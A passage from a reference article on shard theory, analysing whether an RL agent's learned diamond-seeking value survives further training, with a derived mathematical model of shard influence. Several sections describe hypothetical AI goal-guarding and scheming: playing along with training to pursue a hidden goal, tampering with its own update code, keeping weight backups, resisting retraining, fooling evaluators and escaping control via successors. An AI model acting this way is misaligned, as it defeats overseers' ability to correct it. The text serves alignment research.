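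This can happen even if the concept doesn't change. Prediction requires information about diamonds to be available somewhere in the network, but that may not be where the diamond shard's connections come from. Chan and colleagues raised the related objection that Wentworth's theorems address how much information a system has, but not how the system encodes it. For example, an encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but someone who can't decrypt it can't use that information.

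Turner's "alien" concepts would be replacements of this kind, and his account and Lang's differ on what would happen to the old concept. If a new circuit takes over the predictions while the diamond shard still earns reward through the old recogniser, Turner would expect the old recogniser to stay, but it would fade if only its usefulness for prediction were keeping it.

Wentworth's hypothesis is that good predictors converge on human concepts. If it is right, a network that gets better at prediction is unlikely to replace "diamond", just as chemists kept using the word after they learned how the carbon atoms are arranged. This requires natural concepts to be fairly separate from one another. A learner could represent a gear's speed and its temperature, or any weighted mixture of the two, and the hypothesis includes the claim that learners use speed and temperature. If there were instead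 a smooth range of concepts close to "diamond", the recogniser could shift along it, with each step slightly improving its predictions, until it fired for something the designers never meant.

Chan and colleagues found that none of the existing theorems showed this kind of separateness. They also mention Charlie Steiner's suggestion that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to help with alignment. Even on the favourable reading, they allow that a larger system might track things in more detail than humans can think about. The diamond concept is probably fairly safe, since diamonds have a precise physical definition. Kindness has no such definition, and a network could refine its concept of kindness in many ways that predict human behaviour well.

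### Byrnes's two learning signals

Lang and Turner might each be right about a different part of the agent. The neuroscience-inspired work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests how. In the introduction to his *Valence* series (2023), he describes the brain as having a model of the world that learns by predicting upcoming sensory input. If someone expects a ball to bounce and it doesn't, they expect something different the next time. The brain also learns from rewards. If the same person drops the ball on their foot and it hurts, they come to see dropping it there as a bad idea.

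In Byrnes's account, a critic learns from past rewards to evaluate whether a thought is a good idea. This evaluation, together with innate signals such as pain, determines the thought's valence. The brain keeps a thought with positive valence, which can then lead to action, and replaces one with negative valence. For example, the thought of walking to get candy appeals to a hungry person because of the candy, even if the walk is no fun.

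One concept can take part in both kinds of learning. Byrnes gives the example of kittens shivering in the rain. The neurons that represent this scene help a person to recognise it and to work out what will happen to the kittens, and they can also bring on tears. In the same way, prediction could maintain an agent's concept of a diamond while reward maintained the appeal of getting one. (Byrnes also thinks that later rewards keep reshaping desires, so the appeal might not last.)

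This compromise requires a concession from Turner, because reward credit couldn't keep the recogniser itself in the weights if rewards trained only a critic that takes its input from the world model. In the agent he describes, the policy gradient reaches the shared layers, so reward and prediction both affect the recogniser. Designers could block the reward updates from reaching those layers, and then only prediction would maintain the recogniser.

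The division also doesn't solve the problem of replacement. If the world model came to represent diamonds in a new way, the critic would have to learn to value them again. Byrnes is also describing brains, and he stresses that he doesn't think any published algorithm works exactly like a brain, so his account supports a claim about policy networks only indirectly.

### Characters learned in pretraining

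Language models blur the division between predicting and acting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting human text requires a model to simulate the people and characters, or personas, who appear in it. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants his friend's job, for example, the model has to represent what he wants and what he would do about it. Post-training, the later training that turns the predictor into an assistant, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

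In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose training rewards the answer *y* to the request *x*. The model's probability for each possible character *c* then changes roughly by Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Suppose the Assistant starts out as a well-meaning programmer with probability 98 per cent and a malicious one with probability 2 per cent. Asked for ordinary code, the well-meaning programmer writes something insecure 1 per cent of the time and the malicious one 50 per cent of the time. A single insecure answer then raises the probability of malice from 2 per cent to about 50 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have provided it, so the answer would barely change that probability.

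Real training is more gradual, but experiments have found both effects. Marks and colleagues report that models trained to write insecure code for ordinary requests later expressed a wish to harm people, and that this didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states.

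In this account, as in Lang's, prediction creates the concepts and later training uses them. Marks and colleagues cite evidence of such reuse, including that tools for reading a model's internal features usually still work after post-training. They also describe a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the misbehaviour of models after this sort of training. It was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. The character seems to have been available before the new training, which gave it more influence.

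Unlike Lang's argument, the persona account also leads to expectations about influence. For example, a language model's Assistant might be a keen diamond collector, and its developers might now reward the model for solving mazes. Collectors are about as likely as anyone else to solve a maze, so this is hardly evidence against the collector, and the interest in diamonds should last even if the mazes had nothing to do with diamonds. Rewarding the model for throwing diamonds into the sea would be evidence against the collector. On the persona account, the effect of training depends on whether someone who loved diamonds would have acted in the rewarded way, while on Turner's account it depends on whether the diamond shard was active and got credit.

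Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities and creates some new internal representations. They also warn that reused representations may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

One of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral predictor that simulates a character. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished user message, so the Assistant wasn't speaking. In the message, the user flips a coin. Heads means a harmless question about dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, the model from before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Training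 the Assistant's preferences had therefore also changed the model's predictions about a coin, which suggests that later training can distort the predictive knowledge that Lang's argument relies on to preserve concepts.

The persona account explains little about a network with no predictive training. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random weights, with no human examples, and that whatever drives those networks can't be a character from a text. They expect that a very large increase in post-training could also make language models less like their pretrained versions. As of February 2026, they had not noticed the account becoming less useful for predicting how assistants behave, although developers had scaled up post-training substantially during 2025.

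## The views that later training replaces the value or that the agent protects it

Turner and Lang both describe something that would keep the diamond recogniser in the network. Other writers doubt that the agent would keep seeking diamonds, even if it could still recognise them. They expect other shards to take over during later training, either because harder tasks require different goals or because the designers sometimes reward the wrong thing. Turner expects the value to last, partly because he thinks the agent will act to protect its interest in diamonds once it understands how training changes it.

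### Goals that come with harder tasks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, thinks the designers face a dilemma. If they only train the agent to approach diamonds, it will never learn to think. If they give it tasks that require thinking, the rewards will reinforce goals that help with thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent might then explore a maze because it likes working things out, and take little interest in the diamond at the exit.

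Turner replied that his curriculum already requires thinking, since it includes chess and difficult mazes with a diamond at the end of each. He agreed that the agent would develop other shards, but asked why they would replace the diamond shard instead of existing alongside it. He also suggested that reward training might mostly rearrange skills the agent had already learned by imitating people. Human experts are often good at spotting which facts matter but bad at weighing them, so a simple formula that uses the same facts can outperform the experts. If the diamond agent improved by rearranging its existing skills, it could become much more capable without acquiring many new goals.

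Turner expects the diamond shard to gain the most because a diamond is present at every reward, but the same reasoning applies to its rivals. The agent's ability to make sense of a new situation also contributes to every reward, and it affects even the choices the agent makes before it has any idea where the diamond is. That ability might remain a tool that the diamond shard uses, or it might become a shard that bids for exploring whatever the agent doesn't yet understand. To tell which had happened, an observer would have to make the agent choose between a diamond and an unexplored room, since the agent's behavior in a maze with a diamond at the exit would not distinguish the two.

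If Soares is right, the diamond shard loses influence once the tasks become hard, and the recogniser may or may not survive. A comparison with people suggests that the loss might be partial. In the discussion of his argument, one commenter noted that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, although evolution favoured those who had many. Another replied that plenty of people still want children for their own sake, even with contraception and careers available.

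Soares is also doubtful about what happens when the agent starts to think about its own values. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency in themselves might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about the people in front of them. A shard with a lot of influence in daily life could still lose, depending on how the agent resolves such a conflict. Turner expects an agent that mostly pursues diamonds to reject any resolution that it predicts will lead to fewer of them. One commenter treated reflection as just another context, and asked how active rewards in mazes would make the diamond shard during reflection. This seems the right question, because a shard could determine every decision in a maze and still barely activate when the agent considers what it wants.

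### When the designers reward the wrong thing

In the comments on Turner's diamond story, Wentworth said that most of its pieces were basically right but that it had a fatal flaw. At the time, the story claimed that a rule like "if diamond" perfectly separated the approaches that earn a reward from those that earn a penalty. That is true only if the designers never make a mistake. Suppose they show the agent 1,000 objects, ten of which are glass imitations that fool them, so they reward the agent for approaching those too. A shard that responds to real diamonds matches the rewards in 990 cases, while a shard that responds to anything the designers would take for a diamond matches them in all 1,000. Wentworth expects the second shard to get more reinforcement and eventually to control the agent.

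Pope replied that learners rarely work out the hidden process behind their data. People learn about the brain's reward circuitry by reading about it, not by noticing what they enjoy, and even neuroscientists don't usually make activating it their main goal. Wentworth answered that the agent would only have to learn a simple pattern in the designers' mistakes, not understand the whole process. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, for example, an AI learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper appeared to be grasping it.

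Turner thought the order of events would protect the diamond shard. When reward training starts, the agent already has a concept of diamonds but has never seen the designers hand out rewards, so the easiest change is to connect the concept it has. He also thought that occasional mistakes would weaken the shard only a little. He asked whether rewarding 99 per cent of approaches to cut gems and 90 per cent of approaches to uncut ones would do anything beyond creating a mild preference for cut gems. Wentworth replied that withholding a deserved reward is generally not very dangerous, but that rewarding something the designers don't want, such as approaching a convincing fake, is dangerous. He added that the agent might well have a concept of things that pass for diamonds, because real stones and good imitations end up in the same sort of jewellery.

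This is a serious problem for Turner, whose contrast cases can include only the fakes that the designers recognise. Predictive training would also keep both concepts available, so Lang's explanation doesn't favour the diamond concept over the lookalike one. Turner replied that the agent would come to value both, and that many of its other rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, would hardly involve the lookalike shard. He expected gradient starvation to hold that shard back. But starvation favours whichever concept gained influence earlier, and if the agent had both concepts before the first reward, it is unclear which would gain influence first.

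They also disagreed about whether it matters that the agent has both shards. Pope expects many shards, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond, which would make the agent prefer some diamonds to others. Turner finds this reassuring because the more shards influence the agent's decisions, the more likely it is that one of them is what the designers wanted. Wentworth thinks that a shard's weight grows exponentially with how well it predicts the reward, so a few mistakes could put the lookalike shards in control. Turner guessed that the harm would be roughly proportional to the rate of mistakes.

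Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend on exponential growth, because any of several conditions would be sufficient. The designers might train the agent for a long time on varied data. Gradient descent might be so good at finding the best fit that imperfect shards die out. Or the shards might compete on winner-take-all terms, so a small but lasting advantage would be enough.

This makes the outcome he predicts harder to avoid, but under any of these conditions the agent still has to keep getting rewards that the diamond shard would not have led it to. Turner pointed out elsewhere in the thread that what an agent learns to exploit depends on what it tries. If the agent can tell glass from diamond and the diamond shard already controls what it approaches, it will rarely walk up to glass and collect the mistaken reward. On Wentworth's view, then, drift should begin with the first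 mistaken rewards and grow with the number the agent collects, while its ability to recognise real diamonds may stay intact.

### Different motives for the same behaviour

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, applies similar reasoning to motivations in general. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, one of them explains that the model is meant to identify which patterns of thinking lead, in training, to actions that help those patterns keep their influence after release. A motivation is more likely to last if it leads to behaviour that training selects, whether or not the designers wanted that motivation.

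Several motivations can meet this condition equally well. The diamond agent might approach diamonds because it wants reward. It might want to fill warehouses with staples one day, and collect diamonds for now so that its designers will release it. Or it might have a mix of habits that happened to earn reward in training, with the diamond shard among them. If all three agents perform perfectly, they behave identically until release. After that, the agent that wants reward might tamper with its scores, and the one that wants staples might try to seize resources. The agent with the mix of habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from its behavior in training.

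The model predicts that the diamond shard keeps its influence where acting on it produces the selected behaviour, and loses influence where it doesn't. When several motivations produce equally good behaviour, selection alone doesn't determine which one prevails, so Turner could accept the model and still argue that the diamond shard wins because it formed early. The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. It also predicts that motivations will keep changing after release, through something like human culture, once AIs have better memory and communicate more effectively.

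### Stopping the updates

If further updates could displace the diamond shard, the designers might try to stop them. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers this option for a brain-like AI, in which rewards update desires separately from beliefs. In Byrnes's view, the longer rewards update an AI's desires, the more closely those desires fit the reward function, including its flaws. This is over-sculpting, and it might eventually lead an AI whose rewards depended on human approval to kidnap people's families to get that approval. If the designers stop the updates too early, the AI is under-sculpted, and its desires depend on what it happened to learn first.

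Turner's story leans towards under-sculpting, because he wants a value the agent formed early to last even if another value might fit the rewards better. Byrnes doubts that early desires are generally the right ones. He expects an AI to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because people get visibly annoyed when they catch it. Stopping the updates would then preserve the wrong desire.

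A more selective approach might do better. Byrnes suggests that human compassion lasts partly because the brain updates its sense of other people's feelings only when someone is physically there. The rest of the time, this sense affects what a person does but doesn't change, so people who get away with letting down an absent friend don't unlearn their concern for friends. Designers could similarly let rewards change the diamond shard's connections only when a diamond is in view, so the connections would stay the same through most of a maze. An ordinary policy gradient has no such restriction. Protecting these connections also wouldn't stop other shards from growing or keep predictive training from changing the recogniser.

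### An agent that guards its own values

An AI might also limit its own updates, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them. He gives Turner's diamond agent as an example of such an AI.

In Turner's story, this becomes possible because predictive training continues while the agent acts. The agent's decisions now affect the data it has to predict, so it learns to predict itself. Turner's example is a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they don't know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag and leave the house. By learning to predict itself, the agent learns which situations activate its shards and, later, how rewards will change them.

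Suppose the agent considers playing chess for a year and predicts that it would end up caring mainly about winning. The diamond shard bids against the plan because it would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner expects the agent to do more than avoid risky situations. It might keep an old copy of its weights to restore if its values shift, cap the activation strength of rival shards, or tamper with the code that updates it. He also expects its shards to eventually reach a settlement, after which its values are stable.

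This protection depends on what kind of shard the agent has. A reflex such as "if diamond seen, then move towards it" produces no bid against a plan to remove the reflex, because the plan doesn't involve walking away from a diamond. A commenter on Byrnes's essay makes a similar point about someone whose quickest route to work goes through a smelly passage. Disliking the smell doesn't stop that person from putting on a mask so that they never smell it. The agent will therefore protect its diamond shard only if that shard has come to bid for plans that lead to more diamonds later. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* includes a related worry that desires about future outcomes might, in the long run, squash desires to be honest or helpful.

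Even a far-sighted agent might not resist every change. Byrnes treats self-protection as a strong default, giving the example of a man working for nuclear disarmament who would turn down a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But people also welcome many changes in what they want and call it getting wiser. Turner says he has sometimes opened a web page after warning himself that it would shift his values in a way he didn't endorse. An agent might also fail to notice a change. Turner imagines an update after which the agent stops pursuing diamonds whenever it sees something red.

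A larger difficulty is that the agent can't protect its values until it understands its training, and by then it has already had a lot of training on chess and mazes. If Soares or Wentworth is right about those stages, the agent will protect whatever replaced the diamond shard. One commenter suggested to Turner that the agent's wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing that stops stranger concepts from replacing it, and Turner agreed that this was possible. If so, the concept would be unprotected for most of training.

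A weaker form of protection might start earlier, because it requires prediction but no understanding of how rewards change values. A LessWrong user gave the example of a keen maths student who tries ketamine before studying. The pleasant evening strengthens the habit of taking it, but the student also learns that the drug ruins their studying, and their much stronger study shard now weighs against taking it. The user proposed testing the idea on an agent that learns to jump high and then finds a potion that weakens its jumps but increases its reward. They tentatively expected the agent to avoid the potion after trying it. A few tries probably wouldn't overcome a strong shard. But if the agent kept sampling the potion, the extra reward would keep strengthening its tendency to take it, so this protection could wear off in long training with plenty of exploration.

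### Controlling what gets the credit

Turner has also described how an agent might protect its values when it can't avoid a reward. He imagines a villain who ties someone to a chair and stimulates their brain's reward circuitry to turn them into an addict. In principle, the victim could pretend so convincingly to be saving a puppy that the reward strengthens their altruism instead. Turner thinks this is possible because credit depends on the state of the brain and not on the outside world, as in his example of the hot stove.

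Turner doubts that people can fool their own brains to this extent, but thinks an AI could probably build exceptions into its own updates. He has tried a modest version himself, on what he admits is a hunch. When a friend compliments something he wrote, he concentrates on the careful thinking that went into it, hoping the reward will strengthen that thinking instead of a desire for approval.

The trick would be harder for a policy network than the puppy example suggests. Merely imagining a diamond while solving a maze would not strengthen the agent's diamond shard. The agent would have to make its choices depend on the shard, for example by taking each turn because it expects a diamond to follow. The rewards would then maintain the shard, but would also strengthen the maze-solving circuits it used.

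Wentworth found the idea interesting but made two objections to it as a general defence. First, the agent has to detach its thinking from reality whenever the relevant reward arrives. That might be feasible for rare and predictable events, but if ordinary experience changes the agent's values all the time, the agent would have to pretend constantly and would be useless for anything else. The diamond agent is normally in this situation, since every maze and every game of chess brings another update. Second, the defence covers only drift caused by rewards. It doesn't help when the agent's concepts shift as it learns more, or when the agent builds a successor that doesn't share its values. Turner replied that drift can also be good, as when someone goes to anger management, and that an AI could seek out rewards that strengthen its concern for people.

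### Whether a guarded goal stays fixed

An agent could also try to protect its values by doing exactly what training rewards, hoping that the updates would leave its goals unchanged. Joe Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis (Section 2.3.1.1 of "Scheming AIs")* examines whether this would work for an AI that wants something its designers don't and behaves as they want so that it can pursue that goal later.

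The strongest version of the claim, which Carlsmith calls the crystallisation hypothesis, is that the AI's goals basically stop changing once it starts to play along with training. He tests this by imagining a trillionaire who offers an altruist billions of dollars, which the altruist could give away, after stacking bricks in a desert for a million years. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely and bad stacking less likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist could well come to love the finer points of brick-stacking and feel revulsion at a badly placed brick. Skills, habits and values may be too entangled for the machine to improve the stacking without changing anything else.

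Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that the goal could also change in another way. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples would both have a reason to do what training rewards, and could do it equally well. The rewards therefore don't favor either goal over the other, and the goal could "float around" under other pressures, such as weight decay.

The diamond agent is better placed as long as its rewards come from diamonds, because a shift towards staples would lower its reward and the updates would correct it. It loses this advantage if the designers switch to mazes with no diamonds. Suppose it still solves these mazes well because it reasons that good performance will let it get back to diamonds later. The diamond shard affects its actions, so on Turner's account the shard gets credit. But a staple shard that led to the same reasoning would get just as much credit. The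 credit would therefore keep the agent motivated to do well in training for the sake of a later goal, but wouldn't keep it interested in diamonds. It might not even preserve that motivation, since the agent could develop a habit of solving mazes directly, without reasoning about its training, and Carlsmith notes that the updates might favour skipping this extra reasoning.

Carlsmith also considers a looser version, in which the goals change somewhat but not enough to make playing along pointless. An AI that wanted paperclips might not much mind becoming one that wants blue paperclips. He is unsure how large the changes would be, but suspects they would be large if training leaves little room for anything but the best-rewarded behaviour. If it leaves more room, the AI might resemble an animal rights activist who works on a factory farm for decades and becomes hardened to the animals there,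 but still donates the wages as planned. An AI might instead set up its own mind to fail whenever its goal changes, but Carlsmith thinks this would be hard, partly because training could remove the arrangement.

If the crystallisation hypothesis is right, an agent's values should stop changing at about the time it begins to reason about its training. If the brick-stacking example is a better guide, they should keep changing towards whatever the new tasks reward. Some language models have resisted retraining in experiments, but the evidence on whether this protects their values is mixed.

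### Values in successor systems

An agent that protected its own weights perfectly could still lose its values by building a new AI. *Value drift threat models* describes an AI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to match human values exactly, and considers how its successors might lose it. The AI builds a successor because its training never discouraged it from making tools or improving how it thinks. The successor has its own mixture of shards and builds another AI. Power-seeking and tool-building are useful in almost any environment, so each generation is likely to acquire them again. Concern for humans is not as widely useful, and each system may understand it differently. If a value has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each new generation in recognisable form, its chance of lasting for ten generations is about 35 per cent.

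The result also depends on which shards are active while the AI designs its successor. People writing moral philosophy often leave out fun, although they care about it the rest of the time. Similarly, a diamond shard that activates when the AI sees diamonds might have little influence on the design of a new AI. If a few shards are much stronger than the rest, the successor might get only those. The AI might notice this and stop it, but it might also see the change as moral progress, as people see the abolition of slavery.

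Neither reward credit nor usefulness for prediction carries a value into a network that starts from new weights. A successor that learned to predict the same world would probably form a diamond recogniser, but it wouldn't seek diamonds unless the old agent or its designers trained it to. Carlsmith raises a similar problem for AIs that play along with training. Suppose a company's current AI has no chance of escaping human control, but the version due in two years might. The current AI gains little by keeping its goals through its own training unless it can also shape the goals of later versions while the company monitors it. Later versions might also develop the same goals by default, if the same kind of training tends to produce them. The diamond agent's successor would then have to learn to value diamonds from the beginning, with the same risk of mistaken rewards and the same hard tasks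 that Soares expects to promote other goals.

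## A mathematical model of shards gaining and losing influence

Turner called it a quantitative question whether the diamond shard keeps its influence while the agent learns to solve mazes, but neither he nor Lang put numbers on it. Lang did write down an equation that makes this possible, for his simple agent with no memory or world model. It gives the agent's action probabilities on observation *o* as

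π(· | o) = softmax( Σᵢ aᵢ(o) · fᵢ(o) )

Here fᵢ(o) is the bid of shard *i*, and aᵢ(o) is its activation strength, which Lang thought might lie between 0 and 1. The softmax function turns the total scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If there are two actions and one scores *g* higher than the other, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which is 50 per cent when *g* is 0 and about 95 per cent when *g* is 3.

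Let the diamond shard be shard 0. Lang saw two ways to learn a new skill such as solving mazes. One changes the diamond shard's bid f₀, and the other lowers its activation strength a₀ while another shard learns the skill.

Activation strength alone doesn't measure influence, because halving a shard's strength and doubling its bid leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Mallen and Shlegeris offer a better measure in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, where they define the influence of a pattern of computation as the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for the agent's actions. In Lang's model, we can measure this by removing the shard from the sum and seeing how much the probabilities change.

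### What one update does to a shard

Neither Lang nor Turner worked out how the policy gradient would change strengths and bids, so the derivation below is this reference's own. Take a single observation and let *b* stand for any of the available actions. Let s(b) be the action's total score, A(b) its advantage, and J the reward the agent can expect. Raising the score of one action takes probability away from all the others, and the effect on expected reward is

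∂J / ∂s(b) = π(b) · A(b)

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give the same expression for an agent that adjusts its scores directly. In Lang's model the scores are sums of strengths times bids. If training can adjust each strength and each score in a bid independently, the chain rule gives

∂J / ∂aᵢ = Σ_b π(b) · A(b) · fᵢ(b) = Cov(A, fᵢ)

∂J / ∂fᵢ(b) = aᵢ · π(b) · A(b)

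Because the average advantage is zero, the sum in the first line is the covariance, under the agent's current policy, between an action's advantage and the score the shard gives it. The covariance is positive if the shard tends to give better-than-average actions high scores, and negative if it tends to give them low scores. The second line describes how what the shard bids for changes. The shard's score for an action rises if the action is better than average, and it rises faster the more active the shard is.

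A shard therefore doesn't gain strength just by being active when a reward arrives. If it gives every action the same score, it has no effect on which action is chosen, and the covariance is zero however strongly it fires and however large the reward. Turner expected the diamond shard to gain the most because a diamond is present at every reward. In Lang's model, the shard gains the most only if its bids favoured the actions that led to the diamond.

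### A junction in a maze

Suppose the agent reaches a junction where turning left leads to the exit and a reward of 1, and turning right leads to a dead end and a reward of 0. The diamond shard is fully active (a₀ = 1). A maze shard, shard 1, is barely active (a₁ = 0.1), but it bids correctly, with scores of (1, 0) for left and right.

If the diamond shard has no preference and bids (0, 0), left scores 0.1 higher than right, so the agent turns left 52 per cent of the time. The gradient on the diamond shard's strength is zero, but its bid still changes. Because the shard is so active, its score for left rises ten times as fast as the maze shard's. Each shard's strength also multiplies the effect of any change in its bid, so the change in the diamond shard's bid affects the agent's behaviour 100 times as much as the change in the maze shard's bid. The diamond shard could easily come to control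 the agent's choice at the junction, as Turner expects. The main competing effect is the change in the maze shard's strength, which accounts for about a third of the first small improvement.

Now suppose the diamond shard has a bad habit and bids (0, 1), perhaps because diamonds used to be on the right. The total scores are 0.1 for left and 1 for right, and the agent turns left with probability 0.289. Turning left is 0.711 better than the policy's average and turning right is 0.289 worse. The gradient on the diamond shard's strength is

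0.289 × 0.711 × 0 + 0.711 × (−0.289) × 1 = −0.206

so training makes the shard less active at this junction. Most of the loss comes from the times when the agent turns left, walks to the exit and finds a diamond. The diamond shard was fully active on those trips too, but it had bid for the other turning.

About 50 per cent of training's first small correction to the gap between the scores comes from the diamond shard changing its bid, 25 per cent from the fall in its strength, and 25 per cent from the rise in the maze shard's strength. The change in the maze shard's bid contributes about half a per cent. Both of Lang's routes therefore operate from the first update.

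### Which route wins

The first update doesn't show where training ends up. For very small steps, it is possible to follow this example exactly, because all the gradients share the factor p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of turning left. Ignoring Lang's suggested ceiling of 1 on activation strengths, the equations give the following course:

| Probability of turning left | Diamond shard's strength | Diamond shard's preference for left (its score for left minus its score for right) | Maze shard's strength |
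|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| 79% | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.29 |

The diamond shard's strength falls by less than a third, then starts to recover because the shard has by then learned to bid for left. But its influence at the junction almost disappears. At the beginning, removing the shard would have raised the probability of turning left from 29 per cent to 52 per cent. Once the agent turns left 95 per cent of the time, removing it would lower that only to about 94 per cent. Someone who measured only the shard's activity would conclude that little had changed.

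The diamond shard's strength stays above zero in this example because strengths and bids have the same learning rate. If strengths learned more than twice as fast as bids, the diamond shard's strength would reach zero before the shard stopped preferring right. Lang expected a new shard to take over because the diamond shard might be hard to extend. In the extreme case, the diamond shard's bid can't change at all, and its strength falls steadily, reaching zero when the agent turns left 98 per cent of the time. The outcome in this example therefore depends on how easily the diamond shard can learn a new bid compared with how easily the network can turn the shard off.

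Real networks don't have separate parameters for strengths and bids, so nobody could read this ratio directly off the weights. The model also covers only one junction. When the agent sees the diamond at the exit, the diamond shard bids for approaching it and gains strength there. If the network can distinguish the exit from the junction, the shard could be inactive for most of the maze and fully active at the end. Turner would probably accept this, since he said he didn't mind other shards guiding the agent in mazes.

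### When the agent has mastered the task

Every gradient in the example contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero once the agent has mastered a task, so reward then hardly changes any of the shards involved. A shard then stays as it is without further credit, provided nothing else changes its weights.

Weight decay is one thing that might. Consider an agent that can approach a diamond or turn away, with a reward of 1 for approaching. Suppose the diamond shard's bid stays at (1, 0) and only its strength *a* can change, again with no ceiling. If each update also removes a thousandth of the strength, then

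change in a = p(1 − p) − 0.001 · a

The two terms balance when *a* is about 5.2 and the agent approaches 99.5 per cent of the time. The first term is the maintaining force that Turner's account requires. It is nearly zero in a skilled agent until the shard has weakened enough to reduce the agent's reward.

If the designers stop rewarding the agent for approaching diamonds, the first term disappears. After 1,000 updates the strength has fallen to 1.9, and the agent approaches 87 per cent of the time. After 5,000 updates this falls to 51 per cent, close to chance. With no weight decay, the strength would stay at 5.2 indefinitely. The shard could also fade faster than under weight decay alone, because walking to a diamond takes time that the agent could spend on something that still earns reward, which makes approaching worse than average.

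The same method shows when reward maintains the diamond recogniser. Let *d* be how strongly the recogniser responds, and m(b) the strength of its connection to the score for action *b*, so that the diamond shard's bid is d · m(b). Then

∂J / ∂d = a₀ · Cov(A, m)

If the shard is inactive, a₀ is zero and the recogniser gets no credit, as Turner's account implies. If the shard is active and its connections favour good actions, reward strengthens the recogniser's response. The covariance can also be negative. At the junction where the diamond shard favours the wrong turning, reward weakens both the shard and the recogniser's response, so an influential shard can weaken the concept it depends on.

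Lang's formal agent has no predictive training. Adding it would update *d*, but it would update a₀ or m(b) only if the network also used them to predict.

### Competition between circuits under weight decay

Weight decay can also decide between two circuits that earn the same reward. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a theory of this for supervised learning. Grokking is a puzzling event in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new examples right, long after its training accuracy became nearly perfect. They suggested that the network contains two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and modelled its scores as a weighted sum:

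o(x) = w_G · o_G(x) + w_M · o_M(x)

This is Lang's equation with two shards whose strengths don't depend on the context. The memorising circuit learns faster and dominates early in training. But the generalising circuit produces equally large scores with smaller weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually moves strength from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, even though both give the right answers on the training data.

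A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient than generalising. When they took a network that had already generalised and trained it further on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorising and its accuracy on new examples collapsed, which they called ungrokking. The theory implies that this collapse requires no new or contradictory examples, and that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit dominates.

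The diamond agent could change in a similar way. A single diamond shard that steers the agent through chess, mazes and errands might be an efficient way to earn reward on all of them. If the designers then trained the agent only on mazes, a small maze shard might earn the same reward with smaller weights. The diamond shard would then lose strength without causing any mistakes. Reward credit can't easily prevent this, because the agent's reward doesn't fall while it happens.

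Varma and colleagues studied supervised classifiers whose circuits produce the same training answers but differ in efficiency. More recently, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied selection by reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, they built language models that behaved as mixtures of ready-made policies, then applied reinforcement learning to see which policy would take over. Their mathematical analysis of these mixtures also bears on Wentworth's claim about how fast a rival shard would grow.

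### Does the better match grow exponentially?

Wentworth expects a shard's weight to grow exponentially with how well it predicts the reward, and one well-known equation does behave like this. In evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation describes how a strategy spreads through a population:

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here wᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, rᵢ is that strategy's average reward, and r̄ is the average reward across the population. Suppose the diamond shard matches the designers' rewards 99 per cent of the time and the lookalike shard matches them every time, so their average rewards are 0.99 and 1. The ratio of the lookalike shard's share to the diamond shard's then grows exponentially. If the lookalike shard starts with a share of 1 per cent, it reaches 50 per cent after about 460 units of time and 99 per cent after about 920.

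An ordinary policy gradient is slower. Barzdukas and colleagues analysed a mixture in which the agent picks one of several fixed policies at random and follows it, with softmax scores ηᵢ determining the shares. They found that

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

The replicator equation corresponds to the same rule without the wᵢ. Including the wᵢ makes rare policies learn slowly. The lookalike shard in the example would then need about 5,400 units of time to draw level, nearly twelve times as long as under the replicator equation. If it started with a share of 0.1 per cent, it would need about 51,000 units with the wᵢ and about 690 without it.

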